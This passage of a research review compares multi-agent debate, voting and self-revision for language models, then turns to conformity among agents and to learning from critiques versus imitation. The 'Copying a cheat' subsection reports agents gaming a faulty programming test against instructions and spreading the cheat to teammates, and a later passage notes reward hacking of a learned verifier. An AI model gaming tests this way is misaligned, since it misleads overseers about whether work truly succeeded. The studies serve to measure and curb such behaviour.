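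Ferreira and colleagues compared debate with voting in 80 three-model teams. Debate averaged 88.4% and voting 89.4%. The difference was small but statistically reliable, and a second set of problems gave a similar result. In teams of five agents drawn from four models, debate and voting roughly tied. Mixing models is still useful, since weak teams sometimes beat their best member by more than ten points, but voting benefited from it slightly more than debate did.

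Giving identical agents different personas did not help as mixing models did. It lowered the accuracy of these small models, most of all when the three personas were nearly identical. Choi and colleagues got a better result on medical questions, where agents with roles such as doctor and psychologist reached 84.2% accuracy in a two-round debate, compared with 82.4% in a vote.

### Results that depend on the question

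An average can hide questions on which debate is the better choice. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) compared a single answer, a vote over three answers, and a debate between two agents followed by a moderator's verdict, limiting each method to 960 written tokens per question. They tested two 8-billion-parameter models on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, and on grade-school math word problems.

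| Model and test | One answer | Three votes | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, MuSiQue | 39.7 | 40.3 | 43.7 |
| Ministral 3, MuSiQue | 48.3 | 49.0 | 47.0 |
| Llama 3.1, word problems | 81.3 | 83.3 | 60.7 |
| Ministral 3, word problems | 90.7 | 74.7 | 79.3 |

No method won every time. Debate won once, but it had an advantage there because it used more tokens within the ceiling. On MuSiQue, a typical debate used 422 to 518 tokens, while a typical vote used 26 to 117. Debate may have been at a disadvantage on the word problems, since each debater had at most 192 tokens for its first answer. Ministral's poor voting result on the word problems probably reflects an unsuitable sampling setting.

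Choosing the right method for each question would raise accuracy on MuSiQue by about 14 points over the best single method. Disagreement among the three votes partly indicates which method to choose. On the 74 questions where Llama's votes all differed, the vote was right 16% of the time and the debate 35%. Without a majority, voting is little better than picking one of the answers at random, so debate has more room to help. When the three votes agreed, debate had no advantage, although some of those unanimous answers were wrong. Using debate only when all three votes differed gained 1.3 points for Llama and 1.7 for Ministral over the best single method, but gains this small could be due to chance.

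### A more favourable test and its limits

The best equal-budget result for discussion comes from Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and estimated each method's computing time. They tried many settings, using up to about 20 times the computing time of a single answer. The best scores were 64.3% for a single answer, 68.7% for voting, 70.0% for debate and 71.4% for a mixture of agents.

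In a mixture of agents, several agents write answers, and agents in the next layer read those answers and combine them into new ones. A last agent then writes the final answer. A good synthesis can keep a right answer that only one agent gave, which a vote can't do. Voting stopped improving at around ten samples, while the mixture kept improving up to the largest setting tested.

Debate answered 13 more of the 1,000 questions correctly than voting did, and the mixture answered 27 more. With 1,000 questions, chance can move a single score near 70% by almost three points in either direction, although differences between methods on the same questions are usually less noisy. Wunderlich and colleagues also chose each method's best setting on the same questions they used for the comparison, which favours debate and the mixture because they have more settings to vary. The mixture's lead is fairly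 good evidence that reading other agents' answers can help, but the evidence for debate is weaker.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also used MMLU-Pro, with another open model, and got the opposite result. Debate scored 1.5 points lower than a vote that used the same number of tokens. In 2023, Huang and colleagues had likewise found no advantage for debate over a vote on word problems when both methods used the same number of answers. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) instead compared debate with agents revising their own answers over several rounds without seeing anyone else's. On hard MMLU questions, self-revision matched or beat debate with all three models tested. One possible reason is that debaters copy their peers, which other experiments have measured directly.

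All these tests give every agent the same question and the same facts, so messages can't add information about the answer, although they may still prompt useful reasoning. If agents hold different evidence, a message can supply a fact that no number of votes would reveal. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this by dividing the evidence for four-option questions among the agents. Debate beat a vote that used less compute, but its accuracy was below both the 25% expected from guessing and the accuracy of a control in which the messages had mismatched content. So at least this model couldn't make good use of the facts the other agents sent.

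### Larger models

Equal-budget tests with frontier models are few. Yoa and colleagues came closer than most by using two commercial models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini, but neither is near today's frontier. They compared a vote over seven answers with a two-round debate among three agents. These are the percentages of correct answers on three sets of mathematics problems:

| Model and test | One agent | Seven votes | Debate |
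|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, MATH-500 | 80.0 | 86.4 | 74.8 |
| Gemini, hardest problems | 55.7 | 56.7 | 56.0 |
| Gemini, altered word problems | 88.4 | 91.2 | 88.6 |
| GPT, MATH-500 | 73.0 | 73.8 | 73.8 |
| GPT, hardest problems | 79.8 | 84.7 | 86.4 |
| GPT, altered word problems | 94.4 | 94.8 | 93.2 |

Debate beat voting once, tied once and lost four times, while using more than twice as many tokens. Its one win was on hard problems, where there is more to correct. However, GPT-4.1-mini scored higher on a set of only the hardest problems than on MATH-500, which covers a range of difficulty. This odd result suggests a problem with how one of the two sets was scored.

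Yoa and colleagues had more success with selective discussion. One agent answers first, and the program consults a peer only if the probabilities of the answer's tokens suggest that the agent is unsure. With Gemini on MATH-500, this was about as accurate as the vote (87.2% versus 86.4%) and used about a fifth as many tokens per question (about 1,100 versus 5,200).

Ferreira and colleagues chose small models because a frontier model gets nearly everything right on the usual benchmarks, which leaves little for a debate to correct. Even with these small models, nothing raised accuracy more than letting agents reason at length on their own and then taking a vote.

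## When do agents copy one another instead of criticising?

A debate can't do much better than a vote if the agents adopt each other's answers without checking them. Readers often can't tell from a transcript whether this happened, because the reasons an agent gives for changing its answer may not have caused the change. Researchers can separate the possible causes in experiments that vary what the agent reads.

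### Separating copying from persuasion

Suppose an agent writes that the price is unchanged, reads a peer's calculation and switches to 96. The calculation may have persuaded it, but it may also have switched because the peer said 96, because extra text of any kind disturbed its reasoning, or because the harness asked the question again. A good test therefore compares the effect of the peer's full message with the effects of the peer's answer alone, irrelevant text and a request to answer again.

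Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) made these comparisons with GPT-4o in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. Five agents separately answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro. On the 1,040 questions where they disagreed, each agent answered again under three conditions, always starting from its original answer. With no information about its peers, an agent changed its answer 37% of the time. Of the agents that kept their answer in that condition, 29% switched to a peer's answer when shown only their peers' answers. These 960 switches are the best candidates for copying, because the agents saw no reasoning they could check. Some may be due to chance, because an agent that kept its answer once might have changed it on another try.

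In another 487 cases, the agent switched to a peer's answer only when it could also read the peers' reasons. These switches were no better than those based on bare answers. They corrected 146 wrong answers and spoiled 166 right ones, compared with 349 corrected and 295 spoiled for bare answers. The rest went from one wrong answer to another. Reasons can persuade an agent of something false, so persuasion isn't always better than copying.

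To test the effect of irrelevant text, Hao and colleagues had a single peer give a wrong answer in 500 cases and varied what accompanied the answer. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model adopted the wrong answer.

| What the peer wrote | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the answer | 64.4 | 20.0 | 23.4 |
| The answer and a claim that it is correct | 64.8 | 23.8 | 37.8 |
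| The answer and general text that solves nothing | 78.2 | 11.8 | 36.4 |
| The answer and a plausible wrong argument | 87.0 | 37.2 | 54.4 |

The researchers chose questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, so its rates are higher than they would be in an ordinary debate. All three models responded most to an argument about the question itself. GPT-4o also responded to empty text that resembled reasoning, while the same text made DeepSeek less likely to go along. Length alone may account for some of the longer messages' effect.

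*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) examined when agents decide to switch answers by making three small open models answer right after reading their peers' messages, before writing any reasoning. Among agents that later switched in the debate, 49% to 65% already gave the new answer, compared with 13% to 35% of agents that changed their answer without reading peers. Agents therefore write much of their reasoning for a switch after deciding to make it. The peer's argument may still have caused the switch, since a model can process an argument while reading it. With Qwen3.5-9B, showing a peer's reasoning without its final answer multiplied the odds of the peer's answer over the agent's own by about 3.7, compared with 1.8 for the answer alone.

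An agent may also go along with its peers while its internal activity still points to its old answer. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked agents questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is. After an agent had answered correctly, three scripted peers all gave the same wrong capital. Between 8% and 90% of agents gave in, depending on the model. Ni and Zou then decoded the words that each model's internal activity was close to producing. In three of four models, agents that had given in still represented the original country, Spain, clearly more often than an unrelated one. This suggests that the agents complied without being persuaded, but it doesn't prove that they kept a hidden belief, because a model can work out "Spain" afresh from the question.

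### Ten identical agents

*The Cost of Consensus* (May 2026) studied debates among ten copies of the same model, testing three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The agents answered separately, then revised twice. Before each revision, every agent read the other nine agents' answers, along with their stated confidence and shortened reasoning. In one control, agents revised their answers without seeing the others' responses. In the other, they read reasoning about unrelated problems.

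The two benchmarks were GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard, a selection of difficult questions on mathematics, physics, logic, econometrics and accounting. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and the last three columns use majority vote.

| Model and test | One agent | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Separate revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
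| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

Debate never beat separate revision, although the differences for Llama are small enough to be due to chance. In five of the six rows, agents did better after reading about unrelated problems than after reading their peers' work on the actual question. Most of debate's gain over one agent therefore came from using ten agents and giving them more attempts.

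The first of three reported failures is that agents adopt the majority answer. On MMLU-Hard, 85.5% of Qwen's agents gave the answer that had been most common among their peers in the previous round, but this figure appears to include agents that already held that answer. On average, 87.2% of the agents in a team agreed before reading anything, and 90.1% agreed after the debate, so copying explains much less than 85.5%. Llama's results are better evidence of copying. On GSM-Hard, agreement among its agents reached 67.6% after debate, compared with 46.5% after separate revision.

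Agents also changed right answers to wrong ones. Ministral did this most often, changing 70.0% of its right answers on GSM-Hard in the last round. In the other five rows, the rate was between 7% and 21%. Copying the majority can't be the main cause of Ministral's losses, because only 26.5% of its agents gave the majority answer, and they agreed less after debate than after separate revision. Reading nine other solutions seems to have disrupted the model's reasoning.

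The last failure is voting away right answers. In Ministral's debates on GSM-Hard, at least one agent finished with the right answer on 53.0% of questions, but the vote was right on only 20.7%, a gap of 32.3 percentage points. Such a gap isn't necessarily a sign of copying. On MMLU-Hard, all three models had a larger gap after separate revision than after debate, because agents that disagree more are more likely to include a right answer by luck. (Ten agents guessing at random among four options would include the right one 94% of the time.)

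Comparing the two methods on the same questions gives clearer evidence that debate can do harm. In 100 cases on GSM-Hard, the Ministral team was right when its agents revised their answers separately but wrong when they debated. In 56 of these cases, most of the agents had been right before the debate.

Debate used 17,400 to 28,600 tokens per question, two to three and a half times as many as separate revision.

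Results were milder for Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on, and its agents changed their answers only 2% to 6% of the time. Debate scored 72.0% on GSM-Hard and 90.0% on MMLU-Hard, compared with 73.6% and 87.0% for separate revision. With only 100 questions per test, neither difference is strong evidence that one method is better. On MMLU-Hard, debate used about 21,500 tokens per question, compared with 13,200 for separate revision.

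### Copying a cheat

Agents can copy a method as well as an answer. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that every correct program failed. Vaid told them not to write code to suit particular tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. Some cheated anyway, for example by making the program return the wrong value that the test expected.

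Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of gpt-5.6-luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a file of their teammates' earlier code, which the harness labelled "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheat gave weak protection. When an AI reviewer assigned the labels, it approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw the reviewed cheats still cheated. In another experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when a note said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater.

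The label seems to act as permission, but agents can also learn from the code how to pass a test that no honest program can pass, and they can still see that code after it is rejected. In the first experiment, every cheater wrote its own code, so the agents were copying the idea rather than the code. Unlike an agent that adopts an unchecked answer, they had good evidence that the method would pass, because they could run the tests. But they ignored the rule against using it.

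Criticism from other agents worked well if it came early. When an unlabelled file contained one cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. Only 12 of 80 did so when an honest agent posted a warning, and 2 of 80 when there were two warnings. Once the file labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning. The effect also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

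The cheating carried over to a second problem mostly within the same conversation, where 70% of agents cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 32% after seeing an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

### Arguments that leave the answers unchanged

A debate can also fail because the agents rarely change their answers in response to the discussion. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had groups of two or three models, including GPT-5.6 models and Qwen3.8-27B, discuss 50 survey questions about political and social issues. At each turn, Qian told the agent to be friendly, neutral or hostile. Depending on the group, agents reported strong agreement with the previous message in 71% to 96% of friendly replies but only 10% to 19% of hostile ones. Yet an agent's first and last choices were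 the same in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons.

Qian also secretly told some agents to oppose the message they were answering. The agents that received these objections changed their choice 7.7% of the time, compared with 6.4% in the ordinary debates.

These agents changed their wording but kept their answers, unlike agents that copy, which change their answers too easily. Telling a critic to be harsh may therefore produce more stated disagreement without affecting the result. But the questions had no right answer, so keeping a view wasn't an error. The agents also had little to argue about, since they strongly agreed with 65% to 92% of messages even under neutral instructions. When an agent strongly agreed with an objection to its own view, it usually changed its choice, although Qian observed only 16 to 20 such turns in each type of two-member group.

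### When copying makes sense

Copying is reasonable when a peer is known to be better and checking takes a lot of effort. Suppose a question has two options, an agent is right 60% of the time, its peer is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 42% of questions, and the peer is right in 86% of those disagreements. A check that identifies the right answer 95% of the time would do only 9 points better than copying on those questions, so it might not be worth the effort. Copying a peer that is only as accurate as the agent would not improve the agent's accuracy.

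This requires knowing which peer is better. Batra and colleagues described a peer as having a strong or poor record on similar questions, and as either a professor or an ordinary member of the public. Changing the record from poor to strong multiplied the odds that an agent gave the peer's answer by 1.8 to 6.7, depending on the model. Changing the status multiplied them by at most 2.2, and the record mattered more in all three models. Giving more weight to the record is sensible if the stated record is true, but the agents could not check it.

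Copying can correct an agent's answer only if at least one of its peers is right. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, half of the agents that started with a wrong answer and kept it when asked again had no correct peer to copy. When a correct peer was available, helpful switches were about 9 points more common than harmful ones, after adjusting for how many peers supported the agent's first answer.

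An agent can benefit from following a majority of equally good peers, as long as they answered independently. If five agents are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 68% of the time, so one agent can raise its own accuracy to 68% by adopting the majority answer. But if all five do this, their next vote is no better than the first. Debates between GPT-4o agents fit this pattern. On disputed questions, individual accuracy was 45.9% when agents read their peers' reasons and 42.2% when they answered again alone. The majority vote over all questions was right 77.35% of the time either way, and the debate used 57% more tokens.

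Repeated copying also makes later agreement weaker evidence. Batra and colleagues calculated how many independent voters three agents are worth:

*n* = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the agents' correctness. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. On questions where the agents initially disagreed, three debaters were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds. Agents that revised alone were equivalent to 1.70 to 2.10.

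### Remedies that researchers have tested

Most debates begin with independent first answers, but agents can still copy one another later, as the experiments with GPT-4o show. Keeping an agent's own answer in view may help. When Ni and Zou replaced that answer with "(answer submitted)", the share of Qwen3.5-4B agents that gave in to three wrong peers rose from 8% to 89%. Seeing its first answer could also make an agent keep a wrong one, but this experiment didn't test that.

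Hiding the vote count could remove some of the pressure to conform. Ni and Zou found that a single peer rarely changed an agent's answer (0% to 10% of the time), although five peers didn't always have more influence than three. *The Cost of Consensus* tested something close to a hidden count by showing each Qwen agent two random peers instead of all nine. The share of agents giving the majority answer fell from 73.4% to 69.4% on GSM-Hard and from 85.5% to 77.2% on MMLU-Hard. Showing fewer peers more than halved token use but barely changed accuracy. A more direct test would show each argument once, without revealing how many agents supported it.

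Requiring agents to give a new reason before switching answers is harder to evaluate. In *Debate, Train, Evolve*, Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025) told each agent to say why its own answer might be wrong and to criticise two peers. It could change its answer only if it added at least one new step of reasoning. They report that this reduced sycophancy and improved performance. But they counted a switch as sycophantic only if the agent adopted a wrong answer without adding new reasoning, so the rule lowers the count almost by definition. An agent could still decide to copy and then write a new step to justify it, which is plausible because many agents decide early.

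Asking agents to state their disagreement helps only if they still disagree. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, collected a private answer from each agent alongside its public one. In their model, *c* is the chance that an agent that disagrees with the majority publicly gives the majority's answer anyway, and *a* is the chance that it then adopts that answer privately too. The net rate at which visible disagreement leads to corrections is γ. A small correct minority grows when (1 − *c*)γ is greater than *ca*, so a team can recover from a wrong majority only if

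*c* < γ / (γ + *a*)

With γ at 0.6 and *a* at 0.5, the team can recover as long as agents withhold their disagreement less than about 55% of the time.

Mansuri and colleagues tested this mainly on tasks where each agent held different clues, so discussion could contribute more than usual. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced withholding and increased the gain from discussion. But when they forced four models to state their private answers, only GPT-4o-mini's teams improved, because the other models' private and public answers already matched. Switching off reasoning also increased the gain, because reasoning made agents more likely to privately adopt the majority's answer.

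Hao and colleagues told agents to think independently in the 20% of cases where a switch seemed most likely. Harmful switches fell by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable change in accuracy. They then used the answer key to select agents that had started with the right answer and kept it when asked again. Among those most at risk of switching, the same kind of instruction raised accuracy by 14.6 points. To select agents this way outside an experiment, the system would need a verifier or some other sign of which answers are right.

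## When does learning from critique beat learning by imitation?

In training, the alternative to imitation is to give a model feedback on its own attempts, either as a score or as a written critique. The best theoretical result in this area covers only scores. The evidence that written critiques add a benefit beyond scores is newer and comes from smaller experiments.

### Mistakes the expert never made

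In supervised fine-tuning on expert solutions, a model learns to continue the expert's text and never practises continuing its own. When it later solves a problem alone and writes a wrong step, it has to continue from that step, but expert solutions contain few wrong steps to learn from.

Robotics researchers studied this problem long before it came up in language models. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, considered a learner that errs with probability ε in the situations an expert encounters. Over *T* steps, it can make up to about *T*²ε mistakes on average. The probability that it leaves the expert's path is about *T*ε when that number is small, and leaving may put it in unfamiliar situations where it errs at every remaining step. With *T* = 100 and ε = 0.001, it can average up to 10 mistakes,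 compared with 0.1 if it only faced situations the expert encounters.

Their remedy, DAgger, lets the learner act and has the expert say what it would have done in each situation the learner reached. The learner then trains on all the advice collected so far, and the cycle repeats. The extra loss now grows as *uT*ε, where *u* is the most that one mistake can add if the expert takes over right after it. Ross and colleagues used the method to steer a car in a racing game and to play Super Mario Bros. DAgger's expert resembles a critic because it responds to the learner's own attempts, but it supplies the right move without explaining what was wrong.

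Later theory is more favourable to imitation. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analysed imitation with the logarithmic loss, the usual training objective for language models. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and the learner uses the same parameters at every step, the number of demonstrations needed grows only in proportion to *T*, the number of steps. Without further assumptions, an expert who watches and advises the learner can't improve on that. If the expert's choices vary at random, however, the number may have to grow with *T*². This exception matters for language models because solutions to mathematics problems vary a great deal.

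### Expert solutions against scored attempts

*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of improving a model that may write at most *H* tokens per question. One learner imitates *n* correct solutions from an expert. The other instead makes *n* attempts of its own, and a verifier scores each one.

The reward is higher the earlier the correct answer appears. Each token scores 0 before the correct answer appears and 1 from then on. With *H* = 10,000, a model that reaches the answer at token 3,000 receives about 7,000, and a model that never reaches it receives 0.

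The imitator's worst-case shortfall from the expert's reward is at least of order *H*/√*n*, while a simple method that uses the verifier has a shortfall of at most order *H*/*n*. Leaving out constants and logarithms, these are of order 100 and 1 when *H* = *n* = 10,000, and 1,000 and 1 when *H* = *n* = 1,000,000, so the gap widens as both budgets grow.

A shortfall of 100 is 1% of the maximum reward here. It could mean that the model finds every answer 100 tokens late, or that it misses 1% of the questions it would otherwise have answered immediately. As a share of the maximum, the imitator's shortfall is 1/√*n*, which shrinks with more data regardless of *H*. The gap therefore widens in tokens, but not necessarily in accuracy.

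The square root arises because an imitator must learn a random habit by watching it. Estimating how often an expert takes each of several routes is like telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 51% of the time, which takes on the order of 10,000 tosses. Consistent right-or-wrong labels are more informative. Each label rules out every candidate verifier that disagrees with it, and the error of the verifiers that remain after *n* labels is typically of order 1/*n*. The learner can then look for attempts that all the remaining verifiers rate highly.

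The result depends on two conditions. First, the model's solutions to the same problem must vary widely in how soon they reach the answer, because the imitator would face little uncertainty if they were all alike. Second, the model must have a reasonable chance of writing a solution clearly better than its own average, because the verifier can only pick out good attempts that the model makes.

Setlur and colleagues checked the second condition on MATH, a set of competition problems. About a quarter of the correct solutions beat the average by the required margin, so the chance that any one attempt does so is roughly a quarter of the model's accuracy. The verifier's bound is divided by this chance, so at 40% accuracy, where the chance is 10%, the shortfall of 1 becomes 10. At 1% accuracy the shortfall becomes 400, which is larger than the imitator's 100. The comparison is rough because the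 other constants are unknown, but it shows how much the verifier's advantage depends on the model already succeeding fairly often.

The proof also restricts the expert to solutions that the original model could plausibly have written. One common way to get such an expert is to sample the model repeatedly and keep the correct attempts. The verifier in the theorem returns only scores, not explanations of where an attempt went wrong, so the theorem supports a model learning from its own scored attempts but doesn't cover verbal criticism.

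### How the theory did in experiments

In a toy task, Setlur and colleagues had GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019, produce a text that contained a hidden sequence of five tokens determined by the question. With 1,024 training examples, the model trained by imitation fell further behind the expert it copied as the token budget grew. The model trained by reinforcement learning with a trained verifier nearly matched the expert up to a much larger budget. Beyond that, the verifier became less accurate, and the model probably learned to exploit its errors (reward hacking). When the researchers made the original model's solutions more uniform, imitation did better than reinforcement learning.

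The experiments on MATH used Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The imitator learned from texts that contained a random number of wrong solutions followed by a right one, to demonstrate searching until something works. The rival method, best-of-*N*, sampled several short solutions and used a trained verifier to choose one. Best-of-*N* matched the imitator with about an eighth of the tokens per question, or with about a sixth of the training data. It also beat s1, a model that other researchers trained on reasoning written by Google's Gemini, when both used the same amount of computation.

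These comparisons show that a verifier is valuable, but they are weaker evidence that a model *learns* better from one. Best-of-*N* leaves the model's parameters unchanged and uses the verifier when the model answers. Setlur and colleagues treat it as a single step of reinforcement learning because longer runs were too expensive. The imitator was also trained on unusual texts, in which a random number of wrong solutions came first. Cleaner worked answers might have narrowed the gap.

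### Training on critiques of other people's answers

Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, replaced the solutions in supervised fine-tuning with written critiques. For a question *x*, an answer *y* and a critique *c*, the two objectives are

imitation: maximise log P(*y* | *x*)

critique fine-tuning: maximise log P(*c* | *x*, *y*)

The model reads a question and someone's answer, and learns to write the critique. At test time, it answers questions directly, without critique or revision. The training is meant to produce a better proposer, although the same data could also help train a critic.

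The data came from WebInstruct, a collection of questions and answers from educational websites, about two thirds of them on mathematics. Other models had tidied the answers without checking them. GPT-4o wrote critiques of 50,000 answers and judged about 56% of the answers correct. For comparison, the researchers trained models to imitate 50,000 of the original answers, 50,000 that GPT-4o had approved, or 50,000 that GPT-4o wrote itself. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

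| Base model | No training | Original answers | Approved answers | GPT-4o's answers | Critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.3 | 16.1 | 21.8 | 24.0 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4 | 20.2 | 38.2 | 36.8 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 35.1 | 40.4 | 50.4 | 57.1 |

Learning from critiques beat the best imitation run by 3.5, 10.4 and 6.7 points on the three models. Imitating the unchecked answers made all three worse, which is unsurprising because so many of those answers were wrong. The researchers chose which version of each model to keep by its score on 500 MATH problems, and MATH is one of the six benchmarks, so the MATH scores may be slightly inflated. Another benchmark, AIME 2024, has only 30 questions. The gains on the larger tests are too big for either problem to explain.

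Training on critiques took 8 GPU-hours, compared with 1,152 for SimpleRL, an open project that trained the same Qwen mathematics model with reinforcement learning. On five benchmarks, the critique-trained model averaged 50.2%, SimpleRL 50.9%, and a version of SimpleRL with no imitation stage 48.9%. The comparison leaves out the cost of having GPT-4o write 50,000 critiques. Critique training also needs a capable teacher, while SimpleRL's method needs only final answers to check against.

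### Was it the critique or the teacher?

A critique from GPT-4o often reveals how GPT-4o would solve the problem, so critique fine-tuning might be an indirect way of imitating a strong teacher.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 57.1% when trained on GPT-4o's critiques and 50.4% when trained on GPT-4o's own solutions, so the strength of the teacher doesn't fully explain the gain from critiques. Even critiques from the weaker GPT-4o-mini gave 52.0%, slightly better than GPT-4o's solutions. The teacher still matters a good deal, because switching from GPT-4o-mini's critiques to GPT-4o's added 5.1 points, more than the 1.6 points separating GPT-4o-mini's critiques from GPT-4o's solutions.

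Critiques also tend to be longer than solutions, so a model trained on critiques gets more text. When Wang and colleagues selected critiques about as long as the solutions, accuracy was 55.2%, and most of the advantage over imitation remained.

It is less clear what the model gains from critiques. Perhaps it helps to see a wrong step next to the reason it fails, which ordinary worked solutions leave out. Tsui's work on the self-correction blind spot is consistent with this, since fine-tuning on examples of correction improved models on problems of a different kind. The gain doesn't seem to come from correcting the model's own mistakes, as in DAgger, because critiques of answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had written itself gave 55.1%, slightly less than critiques of the website answers.

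The critiques did not need to be fully accurate. The researchers read 50 of GPT-4o's critiques and found errors in roughly 20%, such as a missed mistake or a correct step marked as wrong. However, when models criticised and refined their own answers, the results were consistently worse than when they answered directly.

In one sense, critique fine-tuning is still imitation, but the model imitates a critic instead of a solver. It doesn't attempt problems or receive scores during training, so the theorem about verifiers doesn't explain the result and isn't confirmed by it.

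### What words add to a score

Reinforcement learning from right-or-wrong scores has a specific weakness that words might fix. In the common group-based version, a model makes several attempts at a question, and the weight of attempt *i* in training is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of *r*) / (standard deviation of *r*)

where *r* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two of eight attempts are right, each right one gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets the same weight, including the good steps of a failed solution. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

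One proposed fix is to replace the single score for each attempt with a score for each token, by showing the model the correct solution, having it reread its own attempt, and recording how much less likely each token now seems. Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026, *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*) tested whether these scores pick out the mistakes in competition-level mathematics and in logic puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth. Other models marked the sentences where each attempt went wrong.

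The researchers compared scores just after the first error with those in sound parts of the same attempt, measuring the difference in standard deviations. A useful signal would react more strongly at the error and make the wrong continuation less likely. For Qwen3-1.7B on the puzzles, giving the model the correct solution changed the reaction by −0.17 and the probability measure by +0.11, both slightly in the wrong direction. With a critique by GPT-5.2 instead, the figures were +0.75 and −0.62. The critique helped by locating the error, since GPT-5.2 had the same correct solution and its critique supplied little new information about the answer.

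This makes sense if finding an error requires reasoning. The attempt has to be compared with the solution step by step, and a model that only rates tokens cannot write out that comparison. Each critique quoted a faulty sentence and gave a reason. The quotation helped most in locating the error, and the reason helped most in correcting it. When a larger model did the scoring, a quotation without a reason made the wrong continuation slightly more likely.

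Locating errors was hard for small models. GPT-5.2's critiques pointed to a place within five sentences of a real error in 57% to 67% of failed attempts, compared with only 18% to 21% for Qwen3-1.7B's critiques of its own work.

The training results are more mixed than the measurements. Maniparambil and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on 320 puzzles and tested it on larger ones.

| Training signal | Accuracy on larger puzzles |
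|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong scores | 50.9 |
| The same, with critiques | 56.4 |
| The same, with token scores from the correct solution | 56.7 |
| The same, with both | 60.6 |
| The same, with both, and the model as its own critic | 59.3 |

Critiques added 5.5 points over plain scores, and token scores added 5.8. Earlier measurements had shown almost nothing useful in the token scores, so they must help in some way other than marking errors. The two gains were largely additive, which suggests that the words in critiques provide something the scores lack. The model's own critiques recovered most of the benefit and took only 6% of the training time.

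The researchers also took four very large puzzles that Olmo-3-7B-Think had failed to solve in 64 attempts. Training with scores alone solved one of them, by luck. Training with critiques solved two of the other three. Critiques should matter most when every attempt fails, because the model then learns nothing from scores, but this was one run on four puzzles. The critic could read the correct solution in all these experiments, so they show that a critique is a good way to convey what a solution contains, but not whether a critic without the solution could do the same.

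### The same feedback in three forms

Words, categories and scores can carry different amounts of information, so a fair test would start from the same judgements and change only their form. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* for eight simulated control tasks, such as parking a car, putting a lid on a box and hammering a nail. The learner had a few expert demonstrations and many imperfect ones.

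A hand-written program labelled each action with three short phrases describing progress on the task, whether the action was good, and how to move instead. A small language model learned to predict these labels from the situation and the action. The controller then trained to imitate the expert and also to choose actions that would receive the expert's labels. The rival versions replaced the phrases with categories or a single number. These are success rates averaged over the eight tasks for two kinds of controller.

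| Controller | Demonstrations only | With a score | With categories | With words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | 72 | 73 | 74 | 79 |
| Diffusion model | 79 | 78 | 79 | 83 |

Scores added almost nothing, and words did at least as well as scores on every task with both controllers. The advantage of words over categories is less certain. With the simple network, categories did better than words on two tasks, and about half of the average difference comes from hammering, where categories did unusually badly.

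Incorrect labels barely helped on the lid task. The simple network succeeded 54.8% of the time with no labels, 80.4% with correct labels and 55.6% when Yang and colleagues shuffled the correct labels among the actions. With labels written by OpenAI's o4-mini, it succeeded 55.2% of the time. o4-mini's advice on how to move matched the program's only 18.8% of the time. Using a larger language model to predict the labels made o4-mini's labels more useful, especially for the diffusion model, but the main results depend on a program written for each task.

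### Training one model on its own debates

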